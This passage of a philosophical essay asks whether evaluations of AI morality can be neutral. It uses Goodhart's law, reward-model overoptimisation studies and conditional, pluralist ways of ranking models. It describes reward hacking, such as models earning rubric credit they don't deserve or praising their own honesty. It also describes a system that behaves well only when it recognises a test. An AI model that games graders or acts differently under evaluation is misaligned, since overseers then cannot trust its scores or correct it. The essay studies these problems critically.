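Designers have to side with one group of users against another to label the comforting lie. A paired-prompt test only requires them to assume that both positions on a topic deserve equally good help, which many people on both sides accept. Placing a model on a map requires an even weaker assumption, that the questions are worth asking. Either test is neutral for users who all accept its assumption, but users are less likely to agree on the one behind paired-prompt tests, as the participant who saw only one side to school vouchers shows.

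None of these tests measures whether a model's values are good. Someone who thinks impartiality is a virtue can count a high even-handedness score in a model's favour, but impartiality is only one virtue. A model could help equally with both positions on all 150 of Anthropic's topics and still help a fraudster empty a pensioner's bank account. Two models could also occupy the same point near Sweden on The Economist's map even if only one of them refused to help the fraudster.

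## What happens when the evaluation becomes a training target

Step 5 of the sceptical argument is that developers use evaluations to train and select systems, and that optimisation amplifies whatever an evaluation rewards. Step 6 is the inference that evaluations therefore spread the moral position built into them. Good evidence supports step 5, but some of it weakens the inference to step 6, because a system trained hard on a score often learns something other than what the designers meant to reward.

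### From a score to a system

An evaluation becomes a training target most directly through reinforcement learning, in which a system produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a reward model, a model trained to predict labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) built two reward models from about 199,000 examples in Delphi's Norm Bank. One learned from the human labels and the other from labels that language models had produced without human help. The second agreed with the human labels on 71 to 75 per cent of new examples. They then used each reward model to train an assistant. The Norm Bank, which Delphi's designers had described as a record of what people think, thus helped determine what an assistant learned to say.

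A grader can also be a language model that checks each answer against a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an answer's score is the combined weight of the desirable criteria it meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Suppose a rubric for the hospital item gives 3 for saying the father was in pain, 2 for acknowledging the daughter's grief, and −3 for stating something false. A gentle truth then earns 8/8, a blunt truth 6/8, a tactful evasion 5/8 and a kind lie 2/8. MoReBench's scores are calculated in much the same way, so a developer could use them as rewards with little change.

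A company can also optimise for an honesty test without training on it, by building twenty versions of an assistant and releasing the one that scores best. And a test can end up in the training data by accident, because developers train models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are public.

Developers' incentives affect all of these routes. A company that wants to rank high on a leaderboard has a reason to train on similar items, try many versions, and not look very hard for leaks.

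### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits that version to Strathern in 1997, though others trace it to Hoskin a year earlier. The paper gives the example of the French colonial government in Hanoi, which paid a bounty for rat tails to get rid of rats. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed and supply more tails.

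*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart happens because anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for luck. If twenty assistants each tell the truth 70 per cent of the time, and each answers ten versions of the hospital item, there is about a 96 per cent chance that at least one scores 9 or 10. A developer who releases the top scorer will believe that it is unusually honest, even though all twenty are equally honest.

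In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes answers into a range where the score no longer tracks the quality it was meant to measure. Among ordinary replies to bereaved relatives, the more informative ones may well be more honest, so a grader could learn to reward information. After enough training, the assistant might read the daughter every entry from her father's last night, including those about his bowel movements. The grader would give this reply a very high score, though its own training included no replies like it.

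Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. For example, honest people often say "I'd rather be straight with you" before giving bad news. If a developer trains an assistant to use the phrase because graders like it, the assistant will soon say it before lies too.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals, like the rat catchers. If a regulator licenses only assistants that pass the hospital item, a company that cares mainly about the licence can train its assistant on versions of that item and ignore every other kind of honesty.

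### How much of a high score is error

The regressional variant is simple enough to calculate. Let the score S of an answer be V + E, where V is how good the answer really is and E is the grader's error. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A developer looks only at answers that scored 3.

V and E have the same distribution, and all we know about these answers is that the two add up to 3. Neither has any claim to a larger share, so each has an expected value of 1.5. In general, when both means are 0, the expected V of an answer with score s is

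s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)),

which here is 3 × 1/2. The answers are better than average, but half of the apparent gain is error. The same thing happens if the developer picks the best of 100 answers. The winner scores about 3.5 on average, while its average V is about 1.8.

Manheim and Garrabrant say that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' theorem can correct for it. Both are right in a way. A developer who knows the two variances can halve every score to report an honest estimate, but the same answer still ranks first.

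In this simple case more optimisation is still worthwhile, since V keeps rising with S, but at half the rate. This result depends on the error being normally distributed, which makes very large errors extremely rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution. If huge errors are fairly common, the highest scores may consist almost entirely of error. They call Goodhart's law weak if over-optimising is useless for the true goal, and strong if it does harm.

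A developer might try to shrink E by asking more people. This works if the labellers' errors are independent, because the errors then tend to cancel out in the average, but it doesn't remove a bias that the labellers share. Suppose they all grew up in places where people think it cruel to be frank about a death, and suppose for now that this makes them overrate comforting replies. If they all overrate a given answer by B, each of them gives it V + B, and the average is V + B however many labellers there are.

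Real labellers have both kinds of error. The table gives the expected V of answers whose average score is 3, when each labeller's error has a total variance of 1.

| Labellers | All error individual | Half the variance shared | All error shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 1.85 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 2.97 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

Adding labellers from the same pool can make things worse in one respect, because their close agreement looks like accuracy. Using labellers from a different pool might reveal a difference between the two groups, but it wouldn't show which group was wrong, just as the difference between Maskelyne's and Kinnebrook's star timings didn't show which man was wrong.

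The bias does damage only because it varies from answer to answer. If the labellers gave every answer half a point too much, the same answer would still score highest. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this fact to distinguish a grader that is merely generous from one that a system has learned to exploit. A fixed bias can't make the training grader's scores rise while a better grader's scores fall. Language models used as graders have biases that do vary between answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model judge's score as the true reward plus a bias term plus noise, and lists biases toward long answers and flattery.

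### Measuring the rise and fall

V is usually unobservable, so researchers who want to see a Goodhart effect need a stand-in for it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of paying people to judge answers, and treated its scores as the gold standard. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. As they optimised a language model against each smaller model, they could also check the gold score at every stage.

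They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell, although the small model's score kept going up. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the ones the language model would ordinarily give. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score climbs to 1 at d = 2 and is back to 0 at d = 4. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up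 to n = 60,000.

Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall in true value, because under the assumptions of the S = V + E example, true value never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the extremal variant. Larger reward models and more comparisons made the decline less severe. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but exploited the reward model by about the same amount.

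*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences with no separate reward model, and finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the rise and fall as established and examines how far a developer can safely optimize with a given number of comparisons.

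The experiment does not capture the gap that matters most to the sceptic, the mismatch between labels and what people actually want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. It treated the gold model's scores as correct by definition, so it could not reveal any mistakes in them. Someone who thinks that the labels on comforting lies are wrong would see that mismatch as the main source of error.

### Gaming a rubric

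Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, tested whether rubrics are harder to exploit than a single overall score, since rubrics state what a good answer contains. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which is also the judge in MoReBench. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the grading. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit and counted how many of these credits all three panel members rejected.

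| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Late in training, the system trained with the weak grader was mostly learning to get credit that, in the panel's opinion, it didn't deserve. Its performance on a separate medical benchmark improved until step 200, but it had lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

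The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size: the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted a related but different point. Graders could easily make these mistakes with moral criteria. If a criterion says "acknowledges the daughter's grief and tells her that her father was in pain", a careless grader might award full marks to an answer that only acknowledges the grief. Training would then teach the model to be sympathetic but evasive, even though the designers wanted it to tell the truth.

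A better grader doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders with the rubric preferred the trained system, while graders without it preferred the original. The trained system's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. An assistant trained on a moral rubric that rewards mentioning considerations might likewise learn to mention more of them and give worse advice.

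Systems can also learn to praise their own work. In one experiment in *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the explanation the user had asked for was missing. The answers' mean score was 0.83, but it fell to 0.42 when a model regraded them with instructions to look for supporting text. An assistant might similarly earn points for honesty by ending its reply to the daughter with "I have been completely honest with you."

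Developers have ways to limit the damage. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the system never optimises against quite the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Gao and colleagues calculate that collecting fresh labels during training should also help. But if those labels come from the same pool of people, they will reintroduce B. Similarly, if a rubric treats every comforting lie as a fault, using a random selection of its criteria doesn't correct that judgement.

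### Leaked and recognised tests

A leaked test is a different problem, because a model can raise its score by remembering answers. Snoswell and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on widely available ethics benchmarks, nearly all of which use a fixed set of cases. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) adds that models are approaching the maximum score on some moral benchmarks. It cites a benchmark by Duan and colleagues that generates new scenarios for each test, on which models did much worse than expected. Memorised answers would explain that result, although the new scenarios may have been harder. The Snoswell and Galatolo papers both name contamination as a risk but don't measure it.

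Leakage supports step 6 less than one might expect. Suppose a model has memorised that the answer to "I broke into a building" is "wrong". It will get the item right, but it may not have picked up any attitude to burglary that would affect its advice to a user planning a break-in. The more the score depends on memory, the less it shows about the model's values, and the less of the designers' moral position the model has absorbed.

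A system that can tell a test from ordinary use raises a similar difficulty. The record in the hospital item is much shorter than a real one, so an assistant could learn to tell the truth when the record is short and to lie when it is long. This could happen without any plan to deceive its developers, because training on short records never penalises lies about long ones. But if a system did pursue goals of its own, it would have a reason to behave well only on tests, which would be a case of adversarial Goodhart. Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak for such strategies in 2022, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of them. In either case, an assistant could get a perfect score on the test and still lie to every daughter in real use.

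### Training on one moral standard and testing on others

Step 6 would have direct support if training a model on one moral standard changed how it behaves on new cases, at the expense of other standards. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) tested this with scenarios that offer two possible actions, such as killing or sparing a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled which action a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose. In the soldier's case, it labelled killing him as the utilitarian's choice and sparing him as the choice of the other two.

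An and Du then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model on 119 scenarios, using the labels of one theory at a time. The model got 3 points for making the theory's choice, lost 1 for making the other choice, and could get up to 2 more for using the theory's vocabulary. They tested it on 50 new scenarios with a prompt that mentioned no theory. The table shows how closely its choices matched each theory, with the three scores scaled to add up to 1.

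| Model | Utilitarian | Deontological | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained on utilitarian labels | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained on deontological labels | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

Training on the virtue labels never raised the virtue score above its starting point. An and Du suspect this is because the model already leaned toward virtue.

Part of the dramatic utilitarian result comes from the experiment's design. Since the scores have to add up to 1, a gain for one theory forces a loss somewhere else. The researchers also kept only scenarios on which the theories disagree, so a model couldn't follow one theory without going against another. They left out cases such as an armed abuser threatening to kill his victim, where all three labels were to shoot him. They reported the best score each model reached on the test scenarios during training,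 which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new scenarios. An and Du say that the utilitarian score dropped in the deontological run, but it rose slightly, from 0.207 to 0.265.

Even with these reservations, the study is evidence that a designer's choice of labels can affect cases the designer never labelled. Training on fewer than 120 labelled scenarios moved a model from mostly agreeing with virtue ethicists to mostly agreeing with utilitarians. The study doesn't show how much a developer's models would change if the labels were mixed in with millions of other examples, or whether training on uncontested cases would favour any theory. Alizadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on moral labels, but they report results for each theory separately and don't report how training on one theory affected results for the others.

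Two studies of models' internal workings give only indirect hints about how far a trained-in standard spreads, because neither examines training. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read moral judgements from the internal states of six models. Probes trained on deontology partly worked on virtue ethics, but probes trained on commonsense morality failed badly on justice. This could mean that models keep some moral standards separate, but the probes also responded to the wording of the test items, which may explain the result. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) suggests less separation. It reports experiments on three models that added a pattern to a model's internal activity to make it reason by a given moral theory, and patterns made for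 competing theories were interchangeable.

### What Goodhart's law cannot show

Goodhart effects occur whenever a proxy is imperfect, whether or not anyone disputes the target. The Hanoi bounty would have failed even if everyone involved had agreed that there should be fewer rats, and Mahmoud and colleagues' system did not go wrong because of a dispute about medical ethics. Training could also ruin an honesty test whose users all accepted the same moral standard. Goodhart effects therefore do not support step 4, the claim that no evaluation of AI morality is neutral.

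Goodhart's law also makes step 6 less straightforward. Optimisation spreads the designers' moral position only if the score tracks that position fairly well. Otherwise, the system learns something else, such as how to sound honest. An assistant that reads out every entry in the hospital record doesn't have the values of the people who labelled the lie wrong, most of whom would be appalled by it. So evaluations spread what they actually reward. In An and Du's experiment, this was close to the chosen theory, while in the rubric experiments it was partly the grader's carelessness. A sceptic can reasonably object to both outcomes, but they call for different remedies, since a more careful grader reduces only the second.

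The law also raises a difficulty for sceptics who deny that there are moral facts. Saying that a score has stopped tracking its target assumes that there is a target. In S = V + E, V is how good the answer really is. If no answer is really better than another, V has no value, and it makes no sense to say that half of a score of 3 is error. Sceptics who rely on the other routes from disagreement don't have this problem, but those who think the moral facts can't be known must admit that nobody can say how large E is.

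A sceptic who denies moral facts can still use the law by redefining the target as some group's values, which is how LaCroix and Luccioni think researchers should talk about alignment. V could be the rating the 200 hospice nurses would give the answer after careful thought. E is then the difference between that rating and the score, and training can still increase it.

But the size of the error now depends on the group. Suppose a reply scores 3, and on reflection the nurses would rate it 3 and bereaved relatives would rate it 1. The score is then correct by the nurses' values and 2 points too high by the relatives'. Similarly, the labellers' shared dislike of frankness about death was a bias only because we supposed that they overrated comforting replies. If the target is their own considered values, and they would stand by the preference, B is part of V.

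A sceptic who complains that training on an evaluation has made an assistant worse has to say whose moral values they are judging it by. Some of the assistant's users will reject those values, just as some reject the designers' labels.

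## Whether an evaluation that is not neutral can still be informative

Critics who conclude that evaluations cannot show whether an AI system's values are good, because no evaluation is neutral, must also assume that a result based on a disputed moral standard is no evidence of goodness to anyone who hasn't already accepted that standard. Similar reasoning, applied more widely, casts doubt on measurements that most people trust, although the assumption looks reasonable for the hospital item.

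### Intelligence tests and medical outcomes

Psychologists and doctors also measure things they can't define without value judgements. *Making Intelligence* treats both "intelligence" and "health" as thick concepts, like "cruel", because people use them to evaluate as well as to describe. The World Health Organization, for example, defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental, and social well-being". Anyone who measures health by this definition has to decide what well-being is.

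Some intelligence researchers have tried to avoid the problem by studying g, a statistical factor that represents what scores on different mental tasks have in common. They can calculate g without a theory of intelligence, but someone still has to choose the tasks, and researchers have long worried that different sets of tasks produce a different g. Researchers also defend intelligence tests by showing that the scores predict health, education and career outcomes, which matter because people value them.

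Suppose a hospital compares two knee operations by how much pain patients report a year later, rather than by how far the knee bends, because its surgeons think pain matters more. That is a value judgement, but patients can still use the result to decide which operation to have. The argument that relying on a value judgement makes a measurement uninformative about what is good proves too much, because it implies that no hospital could find out whether its patients were getting better.

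The sceptic can answer that nearly all patients want less pain, so the users of the result share the surgeons' value judgement. When users don't share the judgement behind a medical measure, it has the same problem as a moral benchmark. Some deaf people don't regard deafness as a disorder. A study might show them that an implant helps a child to hear speech, but not that it makes the child healthier. Many critics of intelligence tests would agree that the scores don't show who is intelligent.

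This is a good answer, but it weakens the sceptic's claim. Value judgements alone no longer make an evaluation uninformative, so the sceptic has to show that the users of a particular evaluation dispute its value judgements. Users do dispute the label on the hospital item, but hardly anyone disputes the label on a case about swindling a pensioner. A test of such cases would be about as informative as the pain scores.

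*Making Intelligence* argues that ethical values should help determine an evaluation's tasks and standards of validity, but that researchers should then judge the results only by whether they are likely to be true. For example, designers who care about honesty may count comforting lies against an assistant, but they shouldn't undercount those lies to favor a company they like.

### Results that name their standard

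Evaluators could also say only that an assistant is good by a named standard, instead of simply calling it good. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova finds a version of this idea in the work of the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who distinguished estimating from appraising. An evaluator estimates when she reports how closely an assistant follows a rule against lying, and appraises when she endorses the rule and praises the assistant for following it. Nagel thought that social scientists could in principle leave appraisal out of their work.

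An estimate of the hospital item might read: "If one should never say what one believes to be false, the assistant replied acceptably in six conversations out of ten." People on both sides of the dispute over comforting lies can accept this sentence, because accepting it doesn't commit them to the condition. The sceptic will say that, for the same reason, it doesn't answer the original question. A regulator who wanted to know whether the assistant behaves well has learned only that it behaves fairly well if a certain moral view is correct.

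However, a conditional result can be evidence for someone who is undecided about the standard. Suppose the regulator is 60 per cent confident that the truth is the only acceptable reply to the daughter, and 40 per cent confident that the lie is. She should then be 60 per cent confident that the assistant replied acceptably if she learns that it told the truth, but only 40 per cent confident if she learns that it lied. The result makes a difference to her even though she hasn't accepted the strict standard, and it would make none only if she thought the two views equally likely. Even someone who is certain that the lie was right can conclude from the result that an assistant that told the truth replied badly.

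The critics' extra assumption is therefore false as stated, at least when the report describes behaviour in enough detail. An overall honesty score of 71 would not help the regulator much, because she could not tell how many points the assistant lost for lies she might excuse.

The sceptic can still make a weaker claim, that an evaluation cannot settle moral disagreements between its users. The evaluation supplies the facts about behaviour and each user supplies the morality, so two regulators who are certain of opposite standards will read the same report and reach opposite verdicts. Nothing in the report helps them find out which of them is right. This seems correct, but each regulator can still learn from the report how the AI behaves.

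Somebody also has to choose the standards that go into the conditional sentences. Alexandrova considers three ways to keep scientists' own values out of this choice in research on well-being. First, scientists could use the idea of well-being held by the community they study, but its members disagree. Second, they could report results for every theory of well-being. Psychologists mainly use three, on which well-being is a balance of positive over negative emotions, satisfaction with one's life, or good functioning. But she sees no reason to stop there, since other traditions identify well-being with knowledge of God or a meditative state. Third, scientists could leave the choice to philosophers and voters. She objects that value judgements come up throughout a study, not only at the start, and that scientists often know things that bear on them. For example, developmental psychologists consider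 attachment crucial to a child's well-being because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans.

*Values in science* (Peters 2020) defends Nagel on all three points. Scientists could use the majority's idea of well-being, or report how many people accept each idea. They could choose a theory just because nobody has yet used it to study a question. And philosophers and voters who did their job properly would listen to the scientists. These replies show that a researcher can report results without endorsing the standard behind them. They are less helpful when someone will act on the evaluation. A researcher has good reason to run a study using a standard that nobody has tested before, but that gives a regulator no reason to license assistants by it.

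Evaluators who report a conditional result must also describe its standard accurately. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* agrees with LaCroix and Luccioni that ethics benchmarks make sense only relative to stated values. But a model can do well on the ETHICS dataset's utilitarianism prompts just by picking the more pleasant scenario, so saying it did well "by utilitarian standards" could mislead even a utilitarian.

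### Longino on open criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino proposes a sense of "objective" in which a measurement can involve values, although people often use the word to mean free of values. Her *How Values Can Be Good for Science* starts from the gap between data and hypotheses. Suppose researchers find that people with more of a certain hormone behave differently. This supports the hypothesis that the hormone causes the behaviour only if the researchers assume that hormones regulate such processes and are not just by-products of them. Social values can enter through such assumptions, and no mechanical procedure will keep them out.

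Researchers often don't notice their own assumptions, but people who don't share them may. Longino therefore thinks that justification depends partly on how a community handles criticism. She sets four conditions. The community needs recognised places for criticism, and its members must change their views in response where necessary. It also needs public standards that determine which criticisms are relevant, and what she calls "tempered equality of intellectual authority", which means roughly that a critic's status alone doesn't decide whether others listen.

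The designers of the hospital item could try to meet these conditions by publishing the case and its label and inviting nurses and bereaved relatives to object. A relative might point out that the case leaves out whether the father wanted his daughter to know how he died. The designers would then have to add this detail or explain why it doesn't matter. Either way, users would have more reason to trust the item than if the designers hadn't published it.

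Longino admits that assumptions shared by everyone in a community escape criticism, a weakness that the sceptic can use. The community may even become more confident in these assumptions because they have survived its procedures. She recommends criticism from outside, but the people who could provide it may live too far away or at another time. Designers and critics who all eat meat could meet all four of her conditions and never ask whether their benchmark should count animal suffering. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, argues that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement within a community about standards that depend on its context. If so, a label can be objective in Longino's sense even if outsiders have good reason to reject it.

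More than one view may also survive criticism. Longino allows for this in science. Biologists who hold the environment constant can learn how genes affect an organism's development but not how the environment does, and the reverse is true of those who study the environment. Both approaches can produce knowledge, even if nobody can combine them into a single account. If both labels on the hospital item survived years of criticism, a regulator would have two well-tested moral views and two scores, and would still have to decide which score to use.

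### Alexandrova on mixed claims

Alexandrova thinks that open criticism is too vague a requirement for what she calls mixed claims. A mixed claim says that one thing causes or correlates with another, and the definition of at least one of them presupposes a moral, prudential (about what is good for a person), political or aesthetic value judgement. One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers need a view about what makes a life go well to measure well-being. "The new training data improved the assistant's values" is mixed in the same way.

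The value judgement in a mixed claim limits what researchers can find. If they measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are, they can't discover that someone who complains constantly is doing well. If they measure it by positive emotions, they can't discover that a tortured artist's life is going well. Likewise, if an evaluation counts every lie as a failure, its designers can't discover that an assistant is better because it lies.

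Alexandrova describes two dangers. One is imposition, in which scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, in which scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgement. Having many rival definitions doesn't remove either danger. Well-being research already has many, and researchers often choose among them for convenience or out of habit.

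She proposes three rules. The first is to state the value judgements behind a measure and acknowledge that others are possible. The second is to check whether the result holds under each of the competing views. Measures of child well-being are designed to pass this check by tracking conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to others, which all the major theories value. Research on income fails it, because whether money makes life better depends on the measure. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

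Her third rule is that when the result depends on the measure, researchers should discuss the choice of measure publicly with experts on the competing theories, the people who do the measuring, the officials who will use the results and a representative sample of those affected. Between 2010 and 2012, Britain's Office for National Statistics did something similar when it published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing. The final measure combines subjective items, such as happiness and a sense of meaning, with objective ones, such as life expectancy.

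Designers could apply the same rules to the hospital item. They would state that they count false statements as failures, then check whether the assistants' ranking changes when comforting lies are counted as acceptable. If it did, they would ask philosophers, regulators, nurses and bereaved relatives to decide on the label together.

Peters thinks Nagel's conditional sentences already deal with both dangers. A published finding that begins "if well-being is life satisfaction" makes the value judgement hard to miss and doesn't impose it on anyone. But a regulator who turns the finding into a licensing rule has to drop the "if", and Alexandrova's third rule gives her a way to decide whether she may.

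The sceptic will reply that a fair procedure doesn't show that its outcome is correct, and Alexandrova doesn't claim that it does. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?* she says the legitimacy of well-being research depends on making value judgements openly and with the relevant people included, not on getting well-being right. Someone who loses the argument over the hospital item may accept the label as a fair shared decision and still think it wrong. She can then conclude from a high score that the assistant meets a fairly chosen standard, but not that its values are good.

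Her procedure may also suit well-being better than morality. Patients plausibly have some authority over how researchers measure their well-being. It is harder to say who has authority over whether an assistant should help people cook meat, since this also affects animals, which nobody can consult.

### Ranking by agreement across standards

Alexandrova's second rule suggests a way to compare AI systems without choosing a single moral standard. Evaluators accept several standards, score each model on all of them, and rank one model above another only if it scores higher on every standard.

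| Standard | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties | 90 | 80 | 60 |
| Consequences | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Character | 70 | 60 | 95 |

P beats Q by ten points on every standard, so P ranks above Q. P beats R on duties and consequences, but R beats P on character, so the rule doesn't rank P against R. It doesn't rank Q against R either, because Q is better only on duties.

"Unranked" doesn't mean "equally good". If the developers improve R by one point on every standard, the new version ranks above the old one. If the old version had been as good as P, the new one would now be better than P. But P scores higher on duties and consequences and lower on character, so the rule still doesn't rank the new version against P.

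The rule has an advantage over an average because it needs no weights. P ranks above Q however much weight each standard gets, whereas the ranking of the two assistants tested on honesty and harm depended on how much honesty counted toward the score. The rule also doesn't require ten points on duties to be worth the same as ten points on character.

Agreement of this kind is the best counterexample to the critics' assumption. A deontologist, a consequentialist and a virtue ethicist can each conclude that P's answers are better than Q's without accepting either of the other two standards. This conclusion is only comparative, since P could outscore Q on all three standards and still be a bad model. To call P good, each would also have to judge its score high enough by their own standard.

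Now suppose someone proposes a fourth standard, that an assistant should respect users' wishes about what they hear. P tells the grieving daughter the truth, while Q tells her what she asked to hear. Over many such cases, P scores 50 on this standard and Q scores 75. P no longer ranks above Q, and none of the three models ranks above any other.

Evaluators who admit more standards can lose rankings but never gain them, because a model that wins on all four standards must already have won on the first three. If a fair coin toss decided which of two models won on each standard, the probability that the same model would win on all k standards would be 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is 25 per cent with three standards, 12.5 per cent with four and about 0.2 per cent with ten. Real moral standards agree far more often than coin tosses would, since nearly all of them condemn fraud and cruelty.

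Removing a standard has the opposite effect. Without the character standard, P would rank above R. The company that built Q therefore has a reason to argue for the fourth standard, and the company that built P has a reason to argue against both that standard and the character standard.

### Who decides which standards count

The evaluators have to decide whether respect for users' wishes belongs on the list. One may reject it because it would reward flattery. Another may think grieving people are entitled to choose what they hear. This is a moral disagreement, and the evaluators can't say whether P ranks above Q until they settle it.

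Evaluators might adopt a rule for deciding which standards to admit, such as a minimum level of public support or a requirement to treat people as equals. A popular prejudice could pass the first rule and fail the second. To choose between the rules, the evaluators need a further moral judgement, which they can also be asked to justify.

The philosopher Anna Leuschner found a similar problem in Longino's theory, which Eigi (2019) summarises as a circle in *How to think about shared norms and pluralism without circularity*. An objective community has to include all the relevant perspectives. It needs objective norms to decide which perspectives are relevant, but only an objective community can produce such norms.

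Eigi replies that members of a community don't need to share a set of beliefs in advance. They need only recognise that they owe one another answers, and can work out their other norms as they go. Her example is the Arctic Climate Impact Assessment of 2005, for which Indigenous people without scientific training contributed their knowledge of snow, ice and weather patterns, and reviewed and wrote parts of the report. This is a plausible account of how a group can start work without first proving that it has the right members, but it doesn't guarantee that the group will agree. The scientists and the Arctic residents were trying to understand the same ice, whereas people may conscientiously answer one another's arguments about comforting lies and still be as divided as when they began.

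An evaluation is neutral if it doesn't require a choice between standards that its users dispute. The regress therefore stops wherever the users agree, even if they can't justify their agreement any further. It would never stop if evaluators needed a judgement that made no moral assumptions. The question is whether people agree more about which standards should be considered than about which standard is right.

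People who disagree about the right answer to a moral question often seem to agree about which answers are reasonable. A nurse who would tell a bereaved daughter the truth may regard a colleague who would lie to her as a decent person with a reasonable view, and both may refuse to consider a standard that permits mocking the bereaved. Snoswell and colleagues rely on a similar distinction between correct and reasonable verdicts. They think that moral ground truth is generally unattainable "outside of extreme cases", but that evaluators can still ask whether a model is reasonable, which for them includes treating similar cases alike and making understandable mistakes. People with different moral views share an interest in these qualities because they make a model easier to predict and cooperate with. But only 10 of the 69 papers in their survey assess whether verdicts are reasonable, so there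 is little evidence about how far evaluators would agree on which ones are.

On some questions, people disagree as deeply about which standards to admit as they do about the question itself. Someone who believes that abortion kills a child may refuse to admit a standard that permits it, and someone on the other side may refuse to admit one that would make a woman continue a pregnancy against her will. The participant who told Stray and colleagues that there were not two sides to school vouchers took the same attitude.

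But evaluators don't have to resolve every such dispute. They can calculate the rankings with and without each contested standard and see which ones change. Whether P ranks above Q depends on the fourth standard, so anyone choosing between those two models has to take a position on it. P and R are unranked with or without it. And if two assistants behave alike except that one helps swindlers and the other refuses, the second will rank higher on nearly any standard that users would seriously propose, even if the regress never ends.

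### Whether evaluations ought to be neutral

A sceptic who criticises an evaluation for not being neutral seems to assume that it should be, which is itself a disputed value judgement. *Making Intelligence* argues that avoiding value judgements in benchmarks is neither possible nor desirable. It suggests that designers ask, for instance, which measures of machine intelligence would help different groups of people to thrive. Fisher and colleagues' proposal to approximate neutrality also rests on a value judgement, namely that neutrality is worth approximating.

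Longino explains why people have wanted science to be free of values. They don't want wishful thinking, or the interests of a favoured group, to determine which theories scientists accept, and they want scientific results to hold for every community. These are good reasons, but they appeal to fairness and truth, which are also values. Longino points out that some people have also used the ideal of value-free science to defend research that ranks women below men in mathematical ability, on the ground that everyone must accept whatever impartial methods show.

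Peters observes that debates about values in science depend on value judgements too. Scientists rely on a value judgement when they define well-being, but whether this makes their science value-laden depends partly on whether one counts the definition as part of science or as something that comes before it. He thinks the facts alone can't settle this, since "science" is a term of praise. One could similarly call an evaluation neutral by saying that it begins only after someone has chosen the moral standard, but someone would still have to make that choice, and users who reject the standard would have the same complaint.

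The sceptic's reasoning therefore also applies to the sceptic's own demand for neutrality. If evaluators can't use a disputed moral standard to show that an assistant's values are good, the sceptic can't use this demand to show that an evaluation is bad, because it is disputed too.

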